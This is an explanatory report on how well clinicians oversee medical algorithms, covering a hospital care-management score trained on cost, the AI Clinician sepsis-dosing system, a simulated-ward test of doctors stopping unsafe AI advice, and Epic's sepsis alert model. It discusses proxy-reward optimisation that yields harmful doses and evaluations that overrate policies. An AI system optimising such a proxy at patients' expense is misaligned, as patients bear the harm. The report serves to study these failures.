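Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied software that American hospitals use to choose patients for extra care. They compared its decisions with an independent measure of the real goal, using the software's scores, its training target and the patients' health records. They also knew which patients ended up in the programme, so they could estimate how much of the software's error the doctors had corrected.

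### The programme and its score

High-risk care management programmes give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to find candidates. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people in the United States each year.

The researchers followed 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm calculated each patient's risk score from the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctor, who received information from the patient's records and a prompt to consider whether the patient would benefit. Doctors received no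 prompt about patients below the 55th percentile.

Automatic identification did not guarantee a place in the programme. Only 1.3% of the sample enrolled, less than half the share that scored above the 97th percentile, so human decisions and rules could still have a large effect on who enrolled.

### Accurate about cost, wrong about need

Developers train a predictive algorithm on past cases with known answers, called labels. Here the label was a patient's total medical spending in the following year. Obermeyer (2024) told the US Senate in *AI will transform medicine and the health care system* that health datasets contain no variable called "future health needs", so the developers used future costs instead. The label has the same role as the reward in reinforcement learning, because training improves the prediction of whatever the label measures.

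The algorithm predicted spending well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. If R is the score, C the cost and H the number of active chronic conditions, the average cost at a given score was roughly equal:

E[C | R, Black] ≈ E[C | R, White]

but the average burden of illness was not:

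E[H | R, Black] > E[H | R, White].

At the 97th percentile of the algorithm's score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

The two results are compatible because spending depends on the care people receive as well as on how ill they are. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients. The gap was $1,144 when the researchers also held the specific conditions constant. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of cover cannot explain the gap. The researchers point to earlier work on transport, job and child-care demands, distrust of the health system and doctors' perceptions of Black patients, but they did not measure how much each contributes.

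Ranking patients accurately by cost therefore meant placing many Black patients below equally sick White patients. These errors came from choosing cost as the target, so predicting cost more accurately would not have removed them.

To test the effect of the label, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new algorithms in the same way on the same kind of data, changing only what each predicted. When the label was total cost, 14.1% of patients in the top 3% of scores were Black. The share was 21.0% for avoidable costs, meaning emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% for active chronic conditions. Compared with the top group from the total cost algorithm, the top group from the chronic conditions algorithm accounted for less of all costs (12.1% instead of 16.5%) but more of all active chronic conditions (14.8% instead of 10.5%).

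Another of their calculations gives a much larger effect. They replaced healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally healthy, which raised the Black share from 17.7% to 46.5%. That calculation used patients' actual illnesses, which are not available to any algorithm in advance, so 26.7% is a better guide to the share a new label could produce.

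### How much the doctors corrected

Obermeyer and colleagues then compared the patients who actually enrolled with four simulated groups of the same size.

The first simulation randomly selected patients at each percentile of the score, matching the share who had actually enrolled. If 10% of patients at the 90th percentile had enrolled, for example, it picked 10% of them at random. This is what enrolment would look like if doctors ignored both race and need among patients with similar scores. The second simulation kept the same number of places at each percentile but gave them to the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions. The other two ignored the original score. One picked the patients with the highest predicted costs overall, and the other picked those with the most predicted conditions.

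| Who gets a place | Black share of enrolled patients | Share of all active chronic conditions | Share of all costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% | 3.3% | 2.9% |
| Lottery within each score band | 18.3% | 3.4% | 4.4% |
| Sickest within each score band | 26.9% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| Highest predicted cost overall | 17.2% | 4.7% | 10.0% |
| Most predicted conditions overall | 29.2% | 7.6% | 6.7% |

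Choosing the sickest patients in each band would have raised the Black share by 8.6 percentage points over the lottery. Actual enrolment raised it by 0.9 points, about a tenth as much. The researchers conclude that doctors "redress a small part of the algorithm's bias", but far less than a different label would. This may overstate the doctors' effect, because the difference between actual enrolment and the lottery was not statistically significant (P = 0.83).

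The figures for chronic conditions, which do not depend on race, are just as discouraging. Enrolled patients had 3.3% of the population's active chronic conditions, slightly less than random selection would have produced. Choosing the patients predicted to be sickest in each band would have nearly doubled that share. The simulation made these predictions using only the previous year's data.

These figures measure the combined result of the doctors' choices and everything else that affected enrolment. They are not detection rates, because nobody reviewed individual decisions and marked them right or wrong.

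### Other explanations for the result

Enrolment also depended on administrative rules about a patient's clinic, whether they lived in a nursing home and whether their insurance had been continuous. The simulations did not model these rules. If the rules excluded Black patients more often, doctors could have corrected the algorithm's choices more than the results show. The rules might also explain why enrolled patients cost less than the lottery's patients, for instance by excluding expensive nursing-home residents.

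Such rules can have a large effect. Obermeyer and colleagues do not name the hospital they studied, but Chicago Booth reports that one of them, Christine Vogeli, worked at Partners HealthCare. Partners, a Massachusetts network, ran a similar programme using cost scores from the company Optum. *Implementing a Hybrid Approach to Select Patients for Care Management* (2016) reports that the Partners algorithm flagged 5,046 Medicare patients in 2013 whom doctors had not reviewed the year before. The programme excluded 1,267 of them, about a quarter, before doctors saw the lists. Some had died, moved, changed insurance or were living in long-term care.

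The doctors also had to decide who would benefit from a care manager, which is a different question from the one in the simulations, because the sickest patient is not always the one who benefits most. *Clinician Considerations When Selecting High-Risk Patients for Care Management* (2015) describes interviews with 20 pairs of doctors and nurse care managers at Partners. All of them considered the patient's home and social support, and 85% considered whether the patient could follow medical instructions and find their way around the health system. They also considered whether other clinicians were already meeting the patient's needs. A doctor could therefore sensibly leave out a very sick patient who already had a good specialist team.

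Doctors judged 86.3% of patients on the 2013 lists to be at high risk and referred 77.2% of those to the programme. Clinical need influenced referrals much less than it influenced judgements of risk. Doctors were more likely to refer patients from poorer areas, which would tend to offset a cost score's bias. But referral also depended heavily on the practice, with rates ranging from 18% at one practice to 96% at another after adjustment for differences between patients.

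The sickest patients are not necessarily those who would benefit most from the programme. This weakens the comparison with them but does not fully excuse the result. A care manager helps people get appointments and follow treatment. Patients whose spending is low because they have poor access to care may need that help, so doctors who recognised the problem would have had a good reason to favour them.

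The error was hard for a doctor to recognise. At Partners, each doctor reviewed between 1 and 39 patients and saw their conditions, use of care and risk score. Black and White patients with the same score differed by an average of about one condition, which is much easier to detect across thousands of patients than in a short list. The Partners lists also contained only about 5% of patients, so doctors reviewing them would not see people whom the score had wrongly left out. The hospital in the Obermeyer study prompted doctors about far more patients, which makes its result more troubling.

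Doctors may not have known what the score meant, either. Obermeyer told the Senate that many developers present cost predictions as predictions of "health risks" or "health needs". A doctor who believes a low score means low need has little reason to look for undertreatment. In the terms of Sterz and colleagues, these doctors had some causal power but poor epistemic access.

### Clinicians who adjust risk scores

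Medicare's Comprehensive Primary Care Plus programme required some clinics to score patients with an algorithm and then have clinicians adjust the scores. The University of Pennsylvania's clinics used a general risk score from Epic, a health records company, rather than the cost score in the Obermeyer study. The evidence from these clinics is therefore more about how clinicians adjust scores than about whether they can recognise when an algorithm predicts the wrong thing.

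In *Clinical Acumen or Biased Clinicians*, Crane-Droesch, Hanish and colleagues compared Black and White patients with similar scores. Clinicians were 1.4 percentage points less likely to review a Black patient's score. When they reviewed one, they raised it slightly more than a White patient's, and Black patients were 0.5 percentage points more likely to enter care management. Enrolment was associated with whether a score was reviewed but not with how much it was adjusted, so the adjustments themselves may have made little difference.

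Black patients' small advantage in enrolment may still be less than their needs justified, because the comparison used the algorithm's score as its measure of health. Weissman, Crane-Droesch and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive Performance and Algorithmic Equity in a Comprehensive Primary Care Plus Two-Step*, compared 463,985 scores with hospital admissions and emergency visits over the next six months and found that the score tended to underestimate risk for Black patients and overestimate it for White patients. Clinicians' adjustments slightly narrowed the gap in accuracy between the groups, but they made predictions worse for both, and the adjusted scores had the same tendency.

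This is weaker evidence against the clinicians than it seems. A clinician may raise a patient's score to get them help, and if the help keeps them out of hospital, the adjustment counts as a bad prediction. Admissions and emergency visits are also a proxy for need, though probably a better one than total spending.

Clinicians did better in Oregon, where *Risk Stratification in Primary Care* (2022) compared a commercial algorithm's scores with the same scores after clinicians had reviewed them. The clinicians left about 86% of 47,940 scores unchanged, and their changes improved the prediction of emergency visits, admissions and deaths. The improvement was not statistically significant for Black patients, who made up only 3% of the group. In interviews, some clinicians said they occasionally raised a score to get a patient more resources, regardless of how they judged the risk.

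Clinicians can therefore add useful information to a score, but they can also add their own biases. *When the Process Is the Problem* (2022) examined 23,836 patients whom an algorithm had found eligible for a large care management programme. After adjustment for medical risk and use of care, the odds that a doctor would select a patient were 26% lower for Asian patients than for White patients, and 21% lower for Spanish speakers than for English speakers.

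### Finding and correcting the flaw

Obermeyer and colleagues could discover that the label was wrong because they had the algorithm's inputs, outputs and objective, which companies rarely share with outsiders. Standard validation might well have missed the problem. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would have passed a conventional test as a reliable, well-measured quantity, and that the model would have passed too.

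After the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and confirmed the result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, without changing the rest of the model. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

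Senator Wyden (2024) identified the developer as Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group. In a 2019 news report preserved by the AI Incident Database, Optum called the researchers' conclusion "misleading", saying that the cost model was only one input to patient selection and that the most important was "the doctor's expertise". The enrolment figures do little to support that defence, because the hospital's selection process, which included doctors, had removed little or none of the bias.

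New York's financial and health regulators told UnitedHealth in October 2019 to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. The company replied that its model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do", according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*. The study supports that statement, but the algorithm's success at predicting cost produced the errors.

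Later work suggests that giving a cost-trained model more inputs can make it worse at finding need. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) trained two models to predict cost, using a synthetic version of the hospital data that the Obermeyer team had released to protect patients' privacy. One model used 128 measures of current health, and the other added past spending and demographic details, for a total of 150 inputs. At every programme size tested, the smaller model selected more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year, and it also selected more Black patients.

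They also prove that a linear model trained on cost will predict need better without a given input if, among patients who match on all the other inputs, a higher value of that input predicts higher cost but lower need, or the reverse. Past spending could work this way if it mainly separates patients with good access to care from those without. The larger model also used race, which Optum's algorithm excluded, so the size of the effect may not carry over to the original product.

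Although one algorithm's label had been corrected, Obermeyer told the Senate in 2024 that many of the biased algorithms were still in use. He proposed that public health programmes pay only for algorithms whose developers disclose what the algorithms predict. This would prevent developers from selling a cost prediction as a measure of need.

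## Reinforcement learning for sepsis dosing

The care programme algorithm had a poor target, and the doctors using it may not have known what its score meant. The AI Clinician, a research system that recommends drug doses for patients with sepsis, has a much better target because its reward depends on whether the patient survives. Its doses can still be wrong, and researchers have used a simulated ward to test whether intensive care doctors would reject dangerous advice from a similar system.

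In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and blood pressure often falls too low to supply them. Doctors raise the pressure with intravenous fluids and then, if that isn't enough, with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Excess fluid accumulates and can contribute to organ failure, while too much vasopressor raises the risk of bleeding and stroke. The traditional target is a mean arterial pressure above 65 mmHg, but *Artificial intelligence in health care* notes that a single target does not suit every patient and that the balance between the two treatments is still disputed. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* points out that some treatment choices lead to fewer deaths than others, but a doctor may be unable to tell which at the time.

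### How the AI Clinician learned its doses

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues described the system in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). They developed it from the records of 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital, using 80% for training and the rest to choose between candidate versions. They excluded patients whose doctors had withdrawn treatment, because those doctors were no longer trying to prolong life.

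The researchers divided up to 72 hours of each patient's stay into four-hour steps. At each step, 48 variables described the patient, including age, blood pressure and laboratory results. A clustering algorithm sorted these descriptions into 750 groups of similar patients, which served as the states. Two more states stood for death and discharge.

Each action combined a dose of fluids with a dose of vasopressors. Each dose had five levels, from none to the highest quarter of the doses doctors had given, which made 25 combinations. For each state and combination, the researchers counted how many patients were in each state four hours later. If 100 patients in one state had received the same combination and 30 of them had moved to another particular state, the model's probability for that move would be 30%.

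The reward was 100 points at the end of the record if the patient survived for 90 days and −100 if the patient died. Earlier steps had no reward. The discount factor γ was 0.99, so survival after 18 four-hour steps was still worth about 84 points at the first step.

The value of giving combination a in state s is then

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × [R(s′) + γV(s′)],

where T is the probability of moving to state s′, R is the reward on arriving there, V is the value of continuing from there under the policy, and the sum covers all possible next states. Training started with a random policy, calculated these values, switched each state to its highest-valued combination and repeated the process until nothing changed. The system never treated a patient. Everything it learned came from records of what doctors had done.

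The resulting policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. In 79,073 admissions to 128 other intensive care units, patients received vasopressors 17% of the time, and the policy would have recommended them 30% of the time. The researchers estimated the policy's value at 84.5 and the doctors' treatment at 56.9. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones.

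An average of 84.5 on this scale implies that at least 92% of patients would survive. In those units, 16.4% of patients died in hospital, so the policy would have had to cut deaths by more than half just by changing the doses of two familiar treatments. An estimate that good needs close examination, especially since new sepsis treatments had not reduced mortality at all in the previous 10 to 15 years.

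### How a survival reward can produce bad doses

Training maximised the 90-day survival that the 750-state model predicted from old records, as a proxy for actual survival, which it could not maximise directly. Surviving for 90 days is close to what patients want, but predicted and actual survival can differ when doctors knew something that the records leave out.

Suppose 100 patients fall into the same state, but half of them look much sicker to the doctor at the bedside, who tends to give those patients a high dose of a drug. Suppose also that the high dose lowers every patient's risk of death by 10 percentage points.

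| Patients | High dose | Low dose |
|---|---|---|
| Look very ill | 20 of 40 die (50%) | 6 of 10 die (60%) |
| Look less ill | 1 of 10 dies (10%) | 8 of 40 die (20%) |
| All, as recorded | 21 of 50 die (42%) | 14 of 50 die (28%) |

The records contain only the last row. In that row, the high dose averages 16 points and the low dose 44, so training picks the low dose, which is worse for every patient. More records of the same kind would lead training to pick the low dose with greater statistical confidence.

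Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019), three of whose seven members had also built the AI Clinician, give an example of this problem in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*. Very sick patients may receive fluids earlier and still do worse, which can make early fluids look harmful. Missing information can also bias a policy towards giving too much fluid. Records do not capture all the fluid that patients lose, so a system may recommend more for a patient who is visibly swollen with it, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Sepsis*. A doctor has a good chance of catching that error because the swelling can be seen at the bedside.

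Rarely tried doses cause a different kind of mistake. Suppose ten dose combinations each have a true survival rate of 80%, and the records hold five patients on each. There is a 98% chance that at least one combination will have no deaths by luck alone, and training will favour it. The AI Clinician's developers limited this risk by discarding transitions seen fewer than five times. But there were 18,750 pairs of states and combinations and, by a rough calculation, only about 200,000 training decisions, an average of between ten and eleven per pair. Replying to critics in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) reported that the recommended combination made up more than 5% of doctors' choices in 513 of the 750 states. In the other 237, doctors had chosen the recommended combination at most 5%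 of the time.

The reward also omits harm short of death. A policy earns 100 points whether a patient recovers fully or survives with permanent kidney damage. It could therefore lead to more kidney damage without losing points, as long as the same number of patients survived. This would be misaligned optimisation even if the patient records were perfect.

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, objected that a reward with no short-term component prevents the system from learning how the drugs relate to blood pressure. They built their own version using data from 5,366 patients and described one patient whose blood pressure stayed below 65 mmHg for hours while their system recommended no treatment. Komorowski and colleagues replied that this was a different model, trained on far fewer patients, and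 that one patient proves little. The patient's doctors had also tolerated a pressure of about 50 mmHg for more than ten hours, which suggests unusual circumstances.

They also defended using survival as the reward. Trials have shown that treatments which improve blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels can worsen long-term survival, and experienced doctors warn junior colleagues against "making the numbers look good". This is a persuasive case against replacing survival with blood pressure, but it doesn't cover survivors' lasting injuries, which the reward could have included alongside survival.

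### A score that favoured giving no drugs

The AI Clinician's estimated value came from weighted importance sampling, a method for evaluating a new policy using old patient records. A patient's record counts heavily if the doctor made the choices the policy would have made, and hardly at all if the doctor did not.

Doctors rarely match the policy's choices over a patient's whole stay. If they matched it half the time, at random, only about 1 record in 16,000 would match through 14 decisions, roughly the average record length. The researchers had 3,417 patients on whom to compare candidate policies. Real agreement is not random, because doctors and the policy agree more easily about the more stable patients, who need little treatment. Gottesman and colleagues report that for one sepsis policy, a cohort of 3,855 patients was equivalent to only a few dozen useful ones.

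Jeter and colleagues noticed a sign of this in the original results. For most of the developers' 500 models, the method scored never using either drug higher than the doctors' actual treatment. Komorowski and colleagues explained that a no-drug policy matches only patients who received neither drug, who are the healthiest. They argued that this could not account for the AI Clinician's score, because the AI Clinician recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave.

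The explanation is probably right, but it also undermines the score. If the method can rank no treatment above real treatment because of which patients it counts, a high score is weak evidence that a policy's doses are better. The developers also used the method to select the best of their 500 models, which favours any model that benefits from the method's flaws. But in their reply they described the system as a proof of concept that was "nowhere near ready" to direct drug doses.

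Critics also disputed the four-hour steps. Within one step, a patient's blood pressure can collapse and then recover after a doctor gives a vasopressor. The averaged record may then show a patient with normal pressure receiving a drug for low pressure. Komorowski and colleagues accepted that four hours was coarse and called it an initial compromise.

Later evidence supports the critics on this point. In *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) examined intensive care records in which a nurse or doctor changed a patient's insulin after an abnormal glucose reading. Grouping the data into fixed steps made the reading appear to follow the change in more than 70% of these cases. They then trained policies on 30 virtual patients with diabetes. Every policy trained on four-hour steps did worse than the simulated clinician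 it had learned from, yet evaluation on the same four-hour data predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved. The simulator spaced its decisions at random, unlike a real ward, and this may exaggerate the effect. In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun found that steps of one or two hours gave the best overall results.

### Penalties for dangerous doses

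Some of the AI Clinician's developers later tried to account for harm in the reward. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) used expert opinion and the medical literature to define four hazardous decisions. Two of them involve central venous pressure, the pressure in the large veins near the heart, which is a rough guide to how much fluid is in the circulation.

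| Patient's condition | Hazardous decision | How often doctors made it in that condition |
|---|---|---|
| Very low blood pressure | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 54% |
| High blood pressure | Highest vasopressor dose | 2.5% |
| Low blood pressure and low central venous pressure | No fluid | 54% |
| Normal blood pressure, high central venous pressure and more than 10 litres of accumulated fluid | Highest fluid dose | 37% |

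The researchers subtracted 30 points for each such decision and retrained the system. Doctors had made one of the four decisions at 21,489 of 984,269 data points, or about 2.2%. The original AI Clinician would have made one at 20,079 data points, and the retrained version at 18,929, or 1.9%.

Retraining therefore removed only about 6% of the original system's hazardous recommendations. This may be partly because the penalty is small compared with the 200-point difference between survival and death, so a policy will still recommend a hazardous action if it appears to improve survival even modestly in the records. Developers who want to rule out a decision can prohibit it rather than penalize it.

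Forbidding these decisions outright would be risky too, because some of them were probably correct. Doctors seem to have tolerated low blood pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well, and they may deliberately raise it after certain brain haemorrhages. Despite the exclusions, the data probably still included some patients who were dying after treatment had stopped. The penalties cover only four hazards, and the researchers name others, such as giving large amounts of fluid to patients with heart failure. Doctors would still have to notice any hazard that nobody thought to list.

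### Doctors in a simulated ward

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, tested whether doctors would notice. They recruited 38 intensive care physicians, from junior trainees to consultants, and put each through six cases in a simulation suite at Imperial College London. The room had a mannequin to examine, a vital signs monitor, a paper chart and a handover note. A member of the research team played the nurse.

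For each case, the doctor assessed the patient and chose hourly doses of fluid and the vasopressor noradrenaline. A screen then showed a recommendation from what the doctor believed was an AI system, with four kinds of explanation, such as which patient data had mattered most. The doctor could change the doses and ask for a senior colleague's opinion. Finally, the researchers put the doctor in the position of a human on the loop by asking whether the doctor would stop the recommendation if it were about to take effect automatically.

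The researchers had written all the recommendations themselves. Each doctor received four safe ones and two unsafe ones, always starting with a safe one, which made 228 trials in all. The unsafe recommendations were for extreme overdoses or underdoses. One sharply increased the vasopressor for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves whose blood pressure was already high.

| Doctors' response | 76 unsafe recommendations | 152 safe recommendations |
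|---|---|---|
| Stopped the recommendation | 83% | 29% |
| Stopped it or asked for a senior opinion | 92% | Not reported |
| Asked for a senior opinion after seeing it | 57% | 36% |

According to the paper's abstract, doctors "rejected" 92% of unsafe advice and 29% of safe advice. Only the 92% figure includes requests for a senior opinion, so 83% is the fairer comparison. Festor and colleagues reasonably expect that a senior doctor would usually reject the unsafe dose, but no senior doctor took part in those decisions. Junior doctors asked for help much more often than senior ones (70% and 28%), but the two groups stopped or escalated similar shares of unsafe advice.

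The doctors' detection rate of 83% is much higher than that of Skitka's students, who followed most of their aid's wrong instructions. Unlike the students, the doctors had already committed to a dose before they saw the advice, so an extreme recommendation differed noticeably from their own figure.

Eye-tracking results from 19 of the doctors are consistent with this. They looked at the AI screen 37% more often when its advice was unsafe, but they did not look more at the explanations or go back more to the chart, the monitor or the patient. They may have remembered what they had read a few minutes earlier. Still, most of them seem to have caught the error by comparing the recommended dose with their own, without investigating where the recommendation had come from. That works when the doctor's own dose is sound and the recommendation is far from it. It would fail if the policy and the doctor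 shared a mistake, or if a harmful recommendation differed only slightly from the usual dose.

Doctors who stopped the advice could still be influenced by it. Doctors changed their prescriptions in 46% of trials after seeing the screen. The researchers calculated how far each doctor had moved towards the recommended dose, as a share of the gap between that dose and the doctor's original one, and found no significant difference between safe and unsafe advice. The doctors most influenced by unsafe advice also tended to ask for a second opinion, which is somewhat reassuring. But a doctor who refuses an overdose and then prescribes slightly more than planned still counts as a success in the detection rate.

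In one of each doctor's two unsafe cases, the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change the doctor's decision on whether to stop the recommended dose. Of the 38 doctors, 36 kept to their decision. The other two, both junior, had intended to stop the unsafe dose but agreed to let it through. Two doctors are too few to estimate how often this would happen on a ward, where the colleague might be a consultant.

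Most of the experiment's features made unsafe advice easier to catch. The doses were extreme, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have inflated the share that doctors stopped. A third of the advice was unsafe. Doctors had no time pressure and no other patients waiting, with about seven minutes planned for each case. They also knew that nobody had yet tested the tool on current patients, which gave them good reason to distrust it. However, a mannequin gives fewer clues than a sick person, and doctors usually set a blood pressure target and let the nurse adjust the dose, rather than prescribing these drugs by the hour.

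### If unsafe advice were rare

About 63 of the 107 stops in the simulation were correct, but only because unsafe recommendations were so common. If only 1 recommendation in 1,000 were unsafe, and doctors still stopped 83% of unsafe and 29% of safe ones, most stops would be wrong. Among 100,000 recommendations, doctors would stop 83 of the 100 unsafe ones and about 29,000 safe ones, or about 350 safe recommendations for each unsafe one.

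Some of these stops may be reasonable disagreements rather than false alarms. Given identical information, the 38 physicians chose widely different doses before they saw any advice, and there is no established right answer to compare them with. A doctor who stops a "safe" dose will give another that may be just as good. The 29% therefore measures disagreement as well as error. If such a stop does the patient almost no harm, even 350 of them could be justified to prevent one serious overdose.

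Needless stops do more harm if the policy really is better than doctors, which is the main reason to build one. Its most valuable recommendations would then be the ones doctors disagree with. Festor and colleagues call this the "mysterious oracle dilemma", in which a doctor has to judge whether unfamiliar advice is better or harmful without knowing why the system gave it. Doctors who stop whatever differs from their usual practice would avoid the policy's worst mistakes but lose most of its benefit. So many needless stops could also make doctors more reluctant to intervene, which would change the rates at which they stop recommendations.

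### Less obvious mistakes

Experiments that use real models' advice avoid the problem of extreme recommendations planted by researchers. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* used the AI Clinician's recommendations in 24 patient scenarios, and doctors shifted their doses significantly in response. This shows that the advice influenced prescribing, which can help or harm patients.

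Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, measured whether AI advice influenced treatment decisions for the better. Their model found the 100 most similar cases in old records and recommended the treatment with the lowest death rate among them, rather than using reinforcement learning. It could therefore make the mistake in the invented example above, where the sickest patients received the better drug. On past records it scored better than doctors overall, but this advantage disappeared in some kinds of complex case.

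The researchers gave six such cases to 228 American critical care physicians. Five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment beforehand. Doctors without advice chose a top-rated treatment 47.1% of the time, while always following the model's single recommendation would have achieved 31.8%. Doctors who saw that recommendation reached 56.3%, which was far better than the model but not significantly better than doctors without advice.

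They achieved this by adjusting poor advice, not by recognising and rejecting it. Seeing a recommendation made them about 19 percentage points more likely to choose exactly that treatment, and the increase did not differ significantly between good and poor advice. But when the advice was poor, 38.8% chose a neighbouring option, such as keeping the recommended fluid but changing the vasopressor, compared with 21.3% when it was good. An oversight system that offers only "accept" and "stop" would not have allowed these adjustments.

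Doctors did worse with advice that was meant to leave them more freedom. Those who saw a list of treatments to avoid chose a top-rated option 42.9% of the time, and some avoided good treatments because those treatments were on the list.

These results are more encouraging than the model's own performance would suggest, but they depend on the experts' ratings. If all five experts shared a mistaken belief about fluids, a doctor who agreed with them would score as correct. The study can therefore show only how well doctors catch errors that leading specialists would recognise from the case description. Finding errors that specialists would also miss requires data on patients' outcomes.

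### Few trials with patients

Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies, published between 2016 and 2026, that trained healthcare policies on past records. Only three tested a policy in a prospective human trial, one of them for insulin. Two others used a simulator, and the remaining 45 relied on past records alone.

Newer work on sepsis drugs has mostly followed the same pattern. A 2025 study in *JAMA* used reinforcement learning to decide when to start vasopressin, another vasopressor. Sivaraman and colleagues list it among evaluations that did not involve clinicians. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* (2026) extended the approach to steroids, again with retrospective data.

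Only testing these policies on patients can show whether they save lives, but researchers also use old records to decide which policies deserve a trial. Frost and colleagues warn that a misleading score could lead researchers to test a harmful policy on patients. The doctors in that trial would have to catch errors that the developers' evaluation had counted as improvements.

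## Sepsis alerts and alarm fatigue

AI systems that recommend treatment doses for sepsis have hardly been used on patients, but hundreds of American hospitals already use AI to warn staff that a patient may be developing sepsis. One of the most widely used systems is the Epic Sepsis Model, from the health records company Epic Systems. The doctors and nurses who receive its alerts must oversee it by dismissing false alerts, acting on true ones and noticing sepsis when no alert appears.

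### A label based on what doctors did

Epic released the first version of its sepsis prediction model in 2018. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra et al., 2024) describes it as a form of logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts from a patient's record and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. The software recalculates the score every 20 minutes and alerts staff when it reaches a set threshold. Epic recommended one between 5 and 8, and the University of Michigan's hospital chose 6.

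To train its sepsis prediction model, Epic needed records of past patients labeled with whether they had sepsis and when it began. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Epic used all cases billed as sepsis and set the onset at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. "However, we know that clinicians miss sepsis," said Karandeep Singh, who helped evaluate the model at Michigan.

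Like cost in the care programme algorithm, this label is a proxy that depends on the care patients received. If nobody recognised a patient's sepsis, the patient would probably be labelled as not having it, and training would push the model towards low scores for similar patients, for whom an alert would be most useful.

The label also made doctors' behaviour a good predictor. The model's inputs included antibiotic orders, which doctors often place because they already suspect sepsis. Suppose a doctor orders blood cultures and antibiotics at 10:05, the score passes the threshold at 10:20, and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 11:00. The alert counts as 40 minutes' warning, even though the doctor acted 15 minutes before it. Researchers call this label leakage because information about the answer leaks into the inputs. It makes the model look more useful than it is.

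### Two tests at Michigan

In 2021 Singh and colleagues published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan from 2018 and 2019. They used a definition of sepsis close to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, rather than billing codes. According to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays that involved sepsis, or 67%, even though it generated alerts for 18% of all stays.

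The model flagged 18% of patients and caught 843 sepsis cases, compared with about 460 if the same share of patients had been flagged at random. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to evaluate about eight patients to find one case, even if they responded only to the first alert for each patient.

A common measure for such models is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team measured 0.63. Singh said that Epic's analysis used a different definition of sepsis but wasn't wrong. UnitedHealth similarly defended its algorithm by saying that it predicted cost accurately. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combines three studies with 922,754 patients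 and gives a similar average AUROC of 0.65, with very large differences between hospitals.

Kamran and colleagues examined what the model could add before doctors acted. They evaluated it on 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, 3,766 of which involved sepsis, and repeated the evaluation with progressively earlier cut-offs.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
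|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Since 4.9% of all patients developed sepsis, the alerts in the last row did no better than picking patients at random. The last row also matters most in practice, because in about 85% of sepsis cases staff had placed one of these orders before the patient met the criteria.

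Leakage doesn't explain the whole decline. Early in a stay the record contains less data, so sepsis is harder for any model to predict. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, leaving out doctors' orders. Between the second and third evaluations, its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. More than half of the fall for Epic's model might therefore have occurred without leakage.

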